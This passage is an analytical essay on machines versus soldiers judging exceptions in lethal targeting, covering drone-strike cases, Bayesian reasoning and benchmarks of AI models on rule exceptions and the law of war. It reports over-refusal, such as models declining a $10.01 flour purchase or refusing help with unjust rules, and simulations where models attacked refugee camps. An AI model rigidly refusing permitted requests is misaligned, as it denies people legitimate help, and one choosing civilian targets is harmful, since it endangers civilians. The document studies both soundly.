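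Setting the software to raise fewer alarms would make it miss more guns, and it already misses some. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville killed another student and himself while Omnilert's system was running. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that he did not show the pistol in view of the cameras using the software, a problem no setting would have fixed. Undark also found little or no evidence that such systems have prevented a shooting in a school or similar setting. The best argument for them is that checking a false alarm does little harm compared with a massacre. That is reasonable as long as someone checks by looking at a picture rather than by sending six police cars.

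Even after software correctly detects a gun, most of the decision about whether to kill the person carrying it remains to be made. Suppose six of the nine guns in the example belong to school police officers, two belong to pupils who want to show them to friends, and one belongs to someone who is about to shoot. Staff should call the police about the two pupils, but officers may not kill them for bringing a gun to school. After the first review, only one alarm in 49, or about 2%, involves an imminent threat. If the software and its reviewers never made another mistake, the figure would rise only to one in ten.

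When the only evidence is an alarm about a gun, the probability that an adult is a real threat is therefore far below 0.29, the lowest of the earlier thresholds for shooting an adult. An officer who arrives may quickly learn enough to justify shooting, for instance if the person aims at somebody, but that justification comes from what the officer sees, not from the alarm.

Gun detection would be right much more often in a war zone. If half of the men in a village carried rifles, about 99.9% of the men flagged by the same software would have a gun. But some of those men would be carrying rifles to guard their goats, and the software could not tell them from the fighters.

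## Drone crews judging whether men are enemies

Drone crews often have to judge whether men with rifles are fighters, which gun-detection software cannot do. They are in no danger themselves and can sometimes watch the same people for hours. Sharkey expects people to read intentions well when they have time to think and can see the surroundings, so drone crews should be good at it. Two American decisions in Afghanistan turned out very differently.

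### Push-ups on a hilltop

*How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) describes a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada who was flying an armed Reaper drone over eastern Afghanistan in August 2007. At two in the morning, Afghan time, he found four men on a hilltop, well placed to ambush an American raiding party a few hours away. Nobody had reported coalition soldiers on the hill. The people in the control room agreed that the men were insurgents, and the pilot's commander, Colonel David Sullivan, ordered the ten-minute countdown to a missile launch.

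Then Sullivan noticed that two of the men were doing push-ups and sit-ups. He had watched small Taliban units for years and thought they "would not be doing exercises". Commanders in Afghanistan asked their units one last time whether anyone was on the hill, and Sullivan saw one of the men pick up a portable phone. The men were American soldiers, and he stopped the strike with minutes to spare.

The story seems to rest on Sullivan's own account, and it flatters him, although he had also ordered the countdown. But it is a good example of what Sharkey has in mind. Few programmers would have thought to list push-ups as a reason to hold fire, and a machine that relied on the reported positions of friendly troops would have launched the missile.

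The push-ups gave Sullivan a reason to doubt the reports, but they did not prove who the men were, since insurgents can exercise too. The phone call established that. A rule requiring a second check with every unit before a strike near friendly troops might have saved the men even if no one had noticed the push-ups. An army could give that rule to a machine, though the checks would cause some delay.

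### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were on an operation in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. A Predator drone followed vehicles that their commander believed were bringing insurgents to outflank him. Coalition aircraft attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians, killing up to 23 and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* states that everyone in the vehicles was a civilian from a group of poor villages in the next province.

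Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, found that the drone's crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs part of the night from McHale's file. The crew at Creech and analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video. The screeners typed what they saw into a chat window, and the drone's pilot passed reports by radio to the troops in Khod.

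At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, did not believe children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report rifles. He then told the troops there were "two possible children", although the screeners had expressed no doubt. He also passed on the screeners' report of a rifle, which they had called only "possible".

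The crew interpreted almost everything else it saw as a sign of hostility.

| What the crew saw | What the crew made of it | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cold patches on the men's chests | Weapons hidden under their clothes | Clothing or belongings |
| A child helping men load a car | The child was "guilty" too | A child helping adults on a journey |
| A scuffle in the back of a pickup | Possible use of human shields | People squeezing into a full truck |
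| Passengers stopping to pray at dawn | Something the Taliban do | The normal dawn prayer |
| A spot on the infrared picture of a truck | A pile of guns | Luggage |

The danger was also exaggerated as the request for support was passed on. The ground commander asked for aircraft in case fighting started, but the helicopter crews heard that troops were already in a fight and that 35 to 50 Taliban were manoeuvring against them. The officer on duty at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks. He woke none of his superiors and did not consult a military lawyer.

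The helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, they had seen brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present. They had expected Taliban fighters, but unlike the drone's crew, they changed their minds when they saw evidence to the contrary.

### Knowledge, doubt and time

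Knowing how enemies behave helps an observer only if he also knows how everyone else behaves. Sullivan and the Uruzgan crew both drew on what they knew about the Taliban. Sullivan knew of something that American soldiers do and the Taliban do not. The sensor operator in Uruzgan remarked that the Taliban pray, but most other Afghans pray too.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact:

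new odds = old odds × *L*

*L* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the men are enemies, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are not. Suppose the people at Creech were 90% sure the men on the hill were insurgents, and the only other possibility was American soldiers. The odds that they were insurgents would then be 9 to 1. If American soldiers are 20 times as likely as insurgents to exercise on a hilltop, *L* is 1/20. Multiplying the odds by *L* reduces them to 0.45 to 1, a probability of about 31%. For the dawn prayer in Uruzgan, *L* is close to 1, so seeing it should hardly have changed the odds.

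The crew's reasoning about weapons broke the rule more obviously. If seeing a weapon makes it more likely that a man is a fighter, seeing none must make it less likely, even if only slightly. The crew counted visible weapons as evidence against the men, but when it saw none it assumed the men were hiding them, so nothing the passengers did with their hands or clothes could have counted in their favour.

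A program that applied Bayes's rule would not make this mistake, but it would need good values for *L*. If engineers trained it on videos that crews like this one had labelled, it could learn to treat praying at dawn as a sign of the Taliban, and it would probably have no value of *L* for push-ups.

Whether doubt could stop a strike also depended on who had it. Sullivan could stop the strike himself. In Uruzgan, the screeners who reported children were in Florida, and their reports reached the ground commander only through a pilot who didn't trust them. U.S. Forces Afghanistan also blamed poorly functioning command posts, which should have given the commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. A machine in the pilot's place could have forwarded the screeners' words unchanged without deciding whom to kill.

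More time did not help the ground commander in Uruzgan. He waited several hours, for which the investigators gave him credit, whereas Sullivan changed his mind within a ten-minute countdown. The special forces' second-in-command told McHale that the impression of an approaching enemy "kept on building". The supposed attack also became more alarming when a heavily armed plane protecting the troops left because it was short of fuel. Sharkey's condition of time to deliberate is therefore not enough unless somebody uses that time to look for evidence against the expected story.

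The men on the hill were also easier to check, because their own army could telephone them, while nobody could telephone the passengers in Uruzgan. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but because humans were involved in both and the outcomes were opposite, it is hard to attribute either outcome simply to the presence of a human being.

### Arkin's case against soldiers

Arkin thinks human conduct in war is a low standard for machines to beat. He calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain" and cites newspaper reports about Uruzgan as evidence that drones can do harm even when a person is directly in charge. He lists causes of war crimes, including revenge, poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would feel no desire for revenge. Schieman explains that it would only need to behave better than soldiers to meet Arkin's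 standard.

His main statistical evidence is a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Most of the questions were about mental health, but some were about the treatment of civilians.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
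| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

More than a third of each group thought torture was acceptable to save a comrade's life, and about 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged their property.

These figures are troubling, and the real amount of misconduct may be higher, since some people will not admit to it even anonymously. But most of the answers concern attitudes, and a soldier who dislikes Iraqis may still obey the rules. The 10% figure covers both assaults and property damage. The team surveyed troops during one violent period of one war, and did not test how often they mistook civilians for fighters. The survey is good evidence for Arkin's claim that anger and contempt endanger civilians, but it provides little evidence about judgements like Sullivan's.

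The *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, is better evidence about judgement. Arkin attributes the mistake to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. According to Chien Wen Chia's analysis, the captain had tentatively decided that the aircraft was hostile. Before he fired, crew members suggested more than once that it might be civilian, but he did not give that possibility enough weight.

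The drone crew in Uruzgan made much the same mistake in a room on another continent, without the fear and noise of a ship in battle. Taking people out of danger is therefore not enough to prevent scenario fulfilment.

Arkin claims that robots "need not be vulnerable" to it. A program can keep several explanations open and give each new fact the same weight whether or not it fits the favoured explanation, which would be an advantage. But like the ethical governor, it would depend on information from other systems and people. Suppose a machine starts with a 10% probability that a convoy is hostile and receives three reports, each with an *L* of 3. The probability should rise to 75% if the reports are independent, but only to 25% if two of them repeat the third. The reports in Uruzgan were not independent, since the pilot treated the screeners' sightings as confirmation of his own. A machine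 that counted every message as new evidence would have become more confident as the same claims were repeated.

### Heller's idealised human

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument that people are a poor standard. He accuses critics of comparing machines with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his emotions and acts as he intends. He argues that no such soldier exists, and that being able to make an accurate decision is different from making one.

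He illustrates this with a scenario that Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, used against autonomous weapons. Children are playing with realistic toy guns while their frightened mother looks on, and a human soldier recognises what is happening. Heller breaks the soldier's task into four steps:

1. He must see that the mother looks afraid and not angry.
2. He must see that the children are playing.
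3. He must infer that they are not taking part in the fighting.
4. He must lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence.

Heller then makes the scene more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently watched a friend die, the boys are 15, and a battle is going on around him. A mistake at any step could kill the boys.

Some of the research he cites supports this well. In one experiment, researchers made police officers anxious, and those officers wrongly shot a surrendering suspect in almost one case in five, about twice as often as calmer officers. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot people not positively identified as combatants. Trained naval officers assessing approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios gave too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and experienced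 officers were as biased as novices.

He is less careful with the shoot or don't-shoot experiments. He says police officers mistakenly shot Black suspects far more often than white ones, but in the experiment he cites, Correll and colleagues tested civilians, not officers.

Sharkey wants armies to spend money on better ethical training instead of robots. Heller replies that training seldom removes biases. Warning people about their biases has little effect, and techniques such as arguing the opposite side take time that soldiers may not have. After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, ordered harder training scenarios and new guidance for drone crews. In August 2021, another American drone attack killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes,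 because the military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one it hit. This failure does not prove the training useless, since nobody knows how many mistakes it prevented.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller idealises the machine. They trace two of his accuracy figures, both about 95%, to manufacturers. One comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. They argue that a machine must be judged by its performance on a battlefield, where small differences from its training data can confuse it and opponents will try to confuse it.

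They also want critics to look at how armies use such systems. They cite a report that a person working with Project Maven, an American programme that uses software to find targets, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. At that rate each target gets 45 seconds, far less time than Sullivan needed to notice the push-ups and act on them. Other machines have already changed the soldier's job, so the soldier a machine would replace is often not the one Heller describes.

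Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects that nobody can compare human and machine errors in targeting without good statistics on the human ones. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, had already partly conceded this, writing that discussion of soldiers' errors rarely goes beyond anecdote and that a systematic comparison with machines is "completely absent".

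In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller answers that psychologists can study such decisions without reproducing a battle, and that armies know how accurately their soldiers shoot. Accurate shooting matters for civilians nearby, but it doesn't help soldiers choose the right person to shoot, and better aim would have made the strike in Uruzgan deadlier.

He also argues that objections about bad data and unrealistic tests apply to people too. An army cannot expose a recruit to every situation or to a realistic fear of death, whereas a machine can train without rest and doesn't need to practise coping with fear. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect testing, but it doesn't show that simulated villages would teach a machine what a real family does on a night journey.

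Heller's conclusion became more cautious. In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obeyed the law better than soldiers. In 2025 he called this possible but not certain in many situations, and accepted that it might never happen in close fighting in towns. He wants the state that uses a weapon to prove that the weapon does at least as well as soldiers in the particular situation. That is a sensible standard, and the dispute is then about what would count as proof.

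### What an error rate leaves out

An army's machines could be worse than its soldiers even if its published figures show that the machines wrongly attack people less than half as often.

| | Wrongful attacks in open country | Wrongful attacks in towns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1 in 100 decisions (1%) | 90 in 900 (10%) | 91 in 1,000 (9.1%) |
| Machines | 18 in 900 decisions (2%) | 20 in 100 (20%) | 38 in 1,000 (3.8%) |

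In this invented example, the machines are twice as bad in both places but look better overall because the army mostly sends them where the decisions are easy. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar point about a rifle, whose tendency to jam cannot be reduced to a single rating from 0 to 1. Comparing particular situations, as Heller insists on doing, avoids this mistake if the situations are narrow enough. "Towns" would be too broad, because it covers both a street battle and a wedding.

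An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. If 100 patrols each face one difficult decision on the same day, and each has an independent 1% chance of a wrongful killing, the army should expect one wrongful killing, and the chance of five or more is below half a percent. If all 100 patrols instead use copies of one program with a fault that causes wrongful killings in a particular kind of weather, and there is a 1% chance of that weather, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance of 100 wrongful killings in a day.

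Different people can also make the same mistake, though usually less uniformly than copies of a machine do. The lawyer who advised that men could not surrender to a helicopter might have given every crew the same advice, and several headquarters believed the same misleading story on the night of the Uruzgan strike. Engineers can correct a machine's fault in every copy, but somebody has to notice it first, and that is harder if the machine's reports list the dead as enemies.

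Soldiers and machines also make different kinds of errors. A machine would not kill from panic or hatred, as a soldier may, but it may mistake an object in a way no person would, as when a school's system took a clarinet for a gun. Villagers who know what frightens soldiers can try to avoid it, but they cannot easily guess what will confuse a program. Comparing total deaths involves a moral judgement, because it assumes that dying from hatred and dying from a software fault are equally bad.

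Some wrongful killings may not count as errors if success is measured by compliance with the law. Heller mainly uses that measure, and he thinks that sparing people whom soldiers may lawfully kill is more likely to make war crueller than kinder. A machine that bombed insurgents at a funeral in an open field could therefore have a perfect record of compliance. In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses Uruzgan to attack the assumption behind this measure, that civilian deaths are regrettable but acceptable whenever the attack was lawful. The summary of McHale's findings criticises training, communication and decisions but mentions no violation of the law of war, so a count of violations might have left out all 23 deaths.

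The last difficulty, and perhaps the worst, is that a crew's decision not to fire usually leaves little record, while armies investigate some wrongful killings. The hilltop case became known because a colonel told a journalist about it. Suppose that crews encounter 100 groups of harmless people who look like fighters, and they kill five groups and spare 95. If the army records all five attacks but only five of the decisions to hold fire, its files will show an error rate of 50%. A machine that attacked ten of 100 such groups and kept complete records would show an error rate of 10%. It would appear five times as good as the crews, although it attacked twice as many harmless groups.

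The bias can also favour the crews. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that the special operations headquarters at first refused to say that civilians had probably died in Uruzgan, despite video of women and children at the scene. If it had never admitted this, the strike might have been recorded as a success for the crew.

A fairer test would show people and machines the same recorded scenes, including many in which investigators later found that the people shown were harmless. The scenes would include friendly troops, families travelling at night and fighters whom a decent soldier would spare, and testers would report the results for each group separately. They would also give both the people and the machines the misleading radio reports, because a crew that sees only the video might recognise the children at once. Even then, the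 human participants would know that no lives were at stake.

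## AI models asked to judge exceptions

Colonel Sullivan, who called off the strike on the men doing push-ups, asked roboticists how they would build software with a "gut instinct or sixth sense". Sharkey, who quoted him in 2012, doubted that anyone could, partly because programmers had no usable definition of a civilian. But engineers now build many programs that sort people, objects and situations without writing such definitions.

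### Learning from examples

To train a model to recognise civilians, engineers would collect thousands of pictures that people had labelled "civilian" or "fighter". A training program runs each picture through the model, compares the model's answer with the label, and slightly adjusts the numbers that produce the answers. After enough repetitions, the model can label new pictures, although nobody has specified what a civilian looks like. Large language models learn from text in a similar way, first by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing and then from examples of good answers. A user can describe men exercising beside their rifles and ask who they are, and the model will give an answer, good or bad, even if nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

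The computer is still carrying out a procedure that somebody wrote, so Sharkey's premise about computers holds. But he is wrong to infer from the lack of a written definition that no program could pick out a civilian. One of his own examples is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that detects a radar signal, checks it against a database and dives onto the radar if it is not friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school, but a model with a camera might learn to recognise the playground next to the school. Whether exception cases have a pattern to learn is a separate, philosophical question.

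Learned models are harder to inspect than written rules. Anyone who reads the ethical governor's rule about landmarks can see that it won't protect a funeral in an open field. Whatever a learned model uses in place of that rule is spread across a vast set of numbers that nobody can read in this way, so an army would have to find the gaps by testing the model.

Sharkey forecast in 2012 that robots might manage limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. That timescale now looks too long, since American schools already use software that finds guns in ordinary camera images, though with many false alarms. Newer models can also accept a picture with a written question about it. But a model could describe a scene accurately and still be wrong about why the people are there. It is still unclear whether Sharkey was right to suspect that human-level discrimination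 may be computationally intractable.

### Breaking everyday rules

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, started from a premise much like Sharkey's, that moral rules "admit of nearly infinite exceptions". They tested models on 148 short stories about three rules: don't jump a queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against cannonballing into the pool. About 900 Americans had judged whether breaking the rule was acceptable, and the majority's answer counted as correct. For example, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go to the front of the line, but fewer than 5% would let someone skip the line because his flight left in three hours.

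The models did badly. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, gave the right answer 64% of the time, barely better than the 61% that a program would get by always answering no. Nearly all its mistakes came from sticking to the rule. Its accuracy rose to 66% when Jin and colleagues asked it about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before asking for a verdict. Its score on F1, a measure that gives less credit for always returning the same answer, rose more, from 54 to 64, compared with 49 for guessing. The model's answers about the rule's purpose were roughly as bad as guesses.

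More capable models were still rigid three years later. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 13 models and 303 Americans ten everyday policies, each with six possible exceptions. In one case, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the shop charges $10.01. About 92% of the people bought the flour, while the models usually refused. People became stricter as the violation grew, but most models hardly did. The OpenAI models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of policy and exception, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48.

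Telling the models to reason as consequentialists or virtue ethicists barely helped, because they used the theory to justify refusing. Further training on people's answers worked much better. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Further training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
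| People's answers with their explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from one policy, tested on the other nine | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The last row is the best evidence here against Sharkey's argument from written definitions. Training on explanations about one policy brought the models closer to people's judgements about unrelated policies, without anyone writing rules for them. For GPT-4o, explanations from 50 people per policy were enough. Armies could interview soldiers who held their fire. A few good explanations might be useful, though the model would also copy any mistakes in them.

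The danger of rigidity depends on the rule. A machine ordered to attack every enemy in an area would kill mourners if it treated its orders as rigidly as these models treated the price of flour. Under police rules, which ban shooting unless certain conditions hold, the same rigidity would mostly protect people. Training a model to be flexible could do harm in such cases, because the model might also relax the rules that protect people. DiSorbo and colleagues checked that their trained models had not simply learned to refuse less often, but none of their policies involved a decision to shoot.

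A model may recognise that a rule is bad and still act on it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven families of models with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined in 75% of their responses, including some where they had engaged with the reason the rule should not apply. Developers train models to refuse requests that look like wrongdoing, so the refusals may reflect caution about helping users more than poor moral judgement, and a weapon's designers would need to know which.

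### When the description changes

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found that models were more willing to break rules when the description gave them a reason. They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas, including one in which the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They then stated the benefits of breaking the rule more explicitly, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

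The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas also changed their judgements when the details changed. A personal tie moved them most, by 12 points, while most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift with them. A good score on a fixed set of cases is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a new one.

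In the hostage dilemma, breaking the rule means killing someone. A vivid account of soldiers in danger could similarly make a model more willing to recommend an attack, even without new facts about the target. People have this weakness too, as Taylor's experiment with dispatchers' messages showed.

Models can also turn a divided human opinion into a nearly uniform one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes research using the Moral Machine, a study that asked people whom a driverless car should spare. Larger models mostly shared the public's preferences but exaggerated them, choosing almost deterministically. A model that followed the majority in this way might spare every bathing enemy if three soldiers in five would do so, and kill every one if only two in five would spare them.

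### Tests based on the law of war

The military tests come closer to Sharkey's subject. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The published averages range from 81% to 95%, while guessing among the three options would score about 33%. The models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on more clear-cut rules.

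These scores are less impressive than they look, because the test mainly measures whether a model knows the rules. In one sample question, an attack is likely to kill 15 civilians. One wrong answer forbids any attack that would kill a civilian, the other allows such attacks without restriction, and the right answer sets out the usual test of proportionality. Another question is about an admiral's or general's financial disclosure form. Other AI models drafted the questions, and people then checked them. Johns and colleagues also reviewed the questions to avoid violence, so that safety filters would not cause refusals. Knowing the rules is useful in an adviser, but Sharkey's argument is about cases where it is not enough.

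*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to propose a course of action in each of 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Three small models complied at 31% to 38.5%. The models seemed to violate legal limits mainly because they failed to identify them. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

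The small models matter because a weapon that has to work without a radio link must carry its model on board. They ran on a gaming laptop and took about 30 seconds per decision. Compressing them cut the time to around 20 seconds, but compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. The large models' scores are therefore a poor guide to what a small drone could do by itself, at least with the hardware and models of early 2026.

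The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made worse decisions when its information was incomplete or contradictory. On a separate 0-to-1 scale of tactical quality, its decisions scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of it, and 0.48 when they replaced 40% with contradictory reports. Models often followed one report and ignored the other, much as the drone crew in Uruzgan did.

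Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, did the scoring, using checklists that military lawyers had written. All three also took the test, and Claude and GPT got the top two scores. Li and colleagues checked the scoring method on 27 scenarios and report that it agreed well with human experts. The large differences between big and small models are probably real, but the narrow gaps among the top models may not be.

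Models may also choose unlawful targets even when the facts are clear. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated conflicts, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model played six governments for 14 turns, choosing three actions a turn from a menu. LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The menu named the targets, which included a refugee camp and a religious gathering, so a failure to recognise civilian targets cannot explain these choices.

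The rate per decision was much lower. A simulation allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 attacks on civilian targets, or about 1.4% of that total. Most of its simulations still included at least one, because small risks add up over many decisions. The long missions Sparrow describes are likely to kill someone who has surrendered for the same reason. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game, and Drinkall does not claim that they would behave the same way after a military contractor had adapted them.

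### What the scores leave out

The moral and military tests have nearly opposite gaps.

| Test | Situations | What answers are measured against | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Queues, property, a pool | The majority of people asked | Yes |
| DiSorbo and colleagues | Everyday policies | People's refusal rates | Yes |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Moral dilemmas, some about killing | A survey on 20 dilemmas | Yes |
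| Johns and colleagues | Military rules | American military documents | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Past battles | Military lawyers' checklists | Not reported |
| Drinkall | Simulated wars | The legal category of the target | Not reported |

None of these tests was designed to measure whether a model would spare an armed person who should not be killed. Li and colleagues come closest, mentioning armed children as one reason models made worse decisions in insurgencies than in wars between states. But they divide their main scores by terrain, type of conflict and balance of forces, not by the kind of person a model might attack.

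Using the law as the answer key would also get some exception cases wrong. The law generally allows soldiers to shoot a bathing enemy, so a model would get full marks for allowing it, even if a decent soldier would not shoot. Asking people what they would do avoids this problem, but the moral tests used members of the public, and soldiers may judge differently. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policies more closely than laypeople do. They also cite a war-game study by Lamparth and others in which models made more aggressive decisions than national security experts, though those decisions concerned strategy rather than whom to shoot.

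All six tests also describe the facts in words. In one question from Johns and colleagues, the unit "identifies hostile intent", which Sharkey thought machines could not do. Similarly, a model told that a child's rifle is empty does not have to work out the most important fact for itself. The tests therefore provide some evidence about the rules claim but very little about the detection claim.

A model's training data may also have included the answers. Scharre's girl and Orwell's half-dressed soldier appear in well-known books, so a model could repeat the author's verdict without being able to judge a similar case. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but they could run their most rigorous check only on open models, because it requires detailed probabilities from inside the model.

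Wording is another source of error. Sauter and Schirmer cite studies in which models changed their moral judgements when researchers paraphrased a dilemma or altered its format. To get stable results, Sauter and Schirmer asked each question 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question forms and two answer orders. A weapon that acts on only one answer will be less reliable than the published score suggests, though it could also average several.

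Opponents will look for weaknesses that these tests do not cover. Johns and colleagues say that their test leaves out deliberate deception and uncertain sensors. Li and colleagues' test partly fills this gap with contradictory reports, but these do not adapt to the model's responses. An enemy who got a copy of the model could try disguises on it until one worked, which he could not do with a particular soldier.

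Testing a model on rare cases takes far more examples than these tests contain. If a model is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, its chance of getting *n* independent cases all right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that is wrong 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of getting five cases of armed children all right, so a test with only five would show very little. The earlier standard for firing on a child was less than one mistake in 200 judgements made with 99.5% certainty. To show with 95% confidence that a machine meets it, testers would need about 600 such judgements without a mistake.

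### A test that would bear on the question

A suitable test would use pairs of filmed scenes differing only in a detail that changes the correct decision. A model that always holds fire, or always attacks anyone carrying a gun, would get one scene in each pair wrong.

| Scene in which to hold fire | Change after which shooting may be right | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Mourners fire rifles into the air | One of them fires at soldiers | The direction of the shots |
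| A wounded man lies beside his rifle | He grabs it and aims | His movement |
| A passer-by picks up the rifle of a gunman he has just shot | The gunman picks it up to continue his attack | What happened a minute earlier |
| A girl reports soldiers' position by radio, and they can leave | She directs mortar fire at soldiers who are trapped | The danger and the other ways to stop it |

The model should be able to wait, give a warning or ask for another camera angle, because a forced choice between shooting and not shooting would exclude the best answer in many of these cases. The test should also include scenes in which nobody could tell whether the rifle was loaded, to check whether the model becomes less confident.

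Soldiers, lawyers and civilians from places where such wars have been fought could judge each scene after learning all the facts. The test should record what percentage of them gave each answer, so that a model gets no credit for certainty where the judges are divided. A separate group of soldiers would take the same test for comparison, and another team would try to fool both the soldiers and the model.

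The scenes would have to be new and be kept secret, or later models could train on them. Filming them would probably require actors, who may not behave like real mourners or frightened children. If each of the four pairs in the table became a category with 600 versions of each scene, the test would need 4,800 films.

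## Proposals for which decisions people must keep

Governments have no results from a test like that, so they have to choose which decisions to leave to people without knowing how well machines would make them. A person can prevent a wrongful killing in an exception case only if they have the time to notice it, the information to recognise it and the authority to stop the attack. Colonel Sullivan had all three when he saw the push-ups. The screeners who saw children in Uruzgan had no authority to stop the attack and could only type what they saw into a chat window.

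Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that human control is meaningless unless the person has enough time and is aware of the context. If designers hand a decision to someone without that time and awareness, that person becomes a scapegoat for the design's faults. The table shows which decision each of four proposals would keep for people.

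| Proposal | What a person decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on machines that target people | Whether to attack a particular person or group | At the time of the attack |
| US policy | Whatever the military considers appropriate | Not fixed |
| Restricted settings | Where, for how long and against what to use the machine | Before activation |
| Advance directives | How the machine should act in situations someone has foreseen | Before deployment |

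### A ban on machines that target people

The ICRC (2022) recommends that states rule out the use of autonomous weapons against human beings. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives treaty wording for this. The wording would ban weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile, the pattern that sets off an attack, represents a person.

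The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know who or what will trigger it, or exactly when. The ICRC concludes on legal grounds that a commander must therefore judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it could make would be lawful. This is possible only if the targets' legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A tank will still be a military objective in an hour, but a bus carrying soldiers may be carrying civilians by then, and a fighter may have surrendered.

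The ICRC adds that people in war move and behave in an "infinite number of constellations". This is close to Sharkey's 2009 phrase and has the same weakness, because one rule can cover endlessly many cases. The point that a person's status can change is stronger. A critic could still reply that the machine might check for surrender just before it fires, so the commander would only have to judge beforehand how reliable that check is. The ICRC answers that the law requires humans to determine whether an attack is lawful, which is roughly Asaro's disputed claim.

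The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes two arguments that support the authority claim and don't depend on the technology. It argues that human agency and responsibility should stay connected to each use of force, and that both the way a person is killed and the result matter to his dignity.

The ban would prevent a machine from choosing to shoot the child with the empty rifle, but a soldier could still make that choice, probably knowing no more than the machine about whether the rifle was loaded. The ban would also forbid a lone machine that held fire until someone shot at it, although an army could get most of the same benefit from a remote-controlled vehicle.

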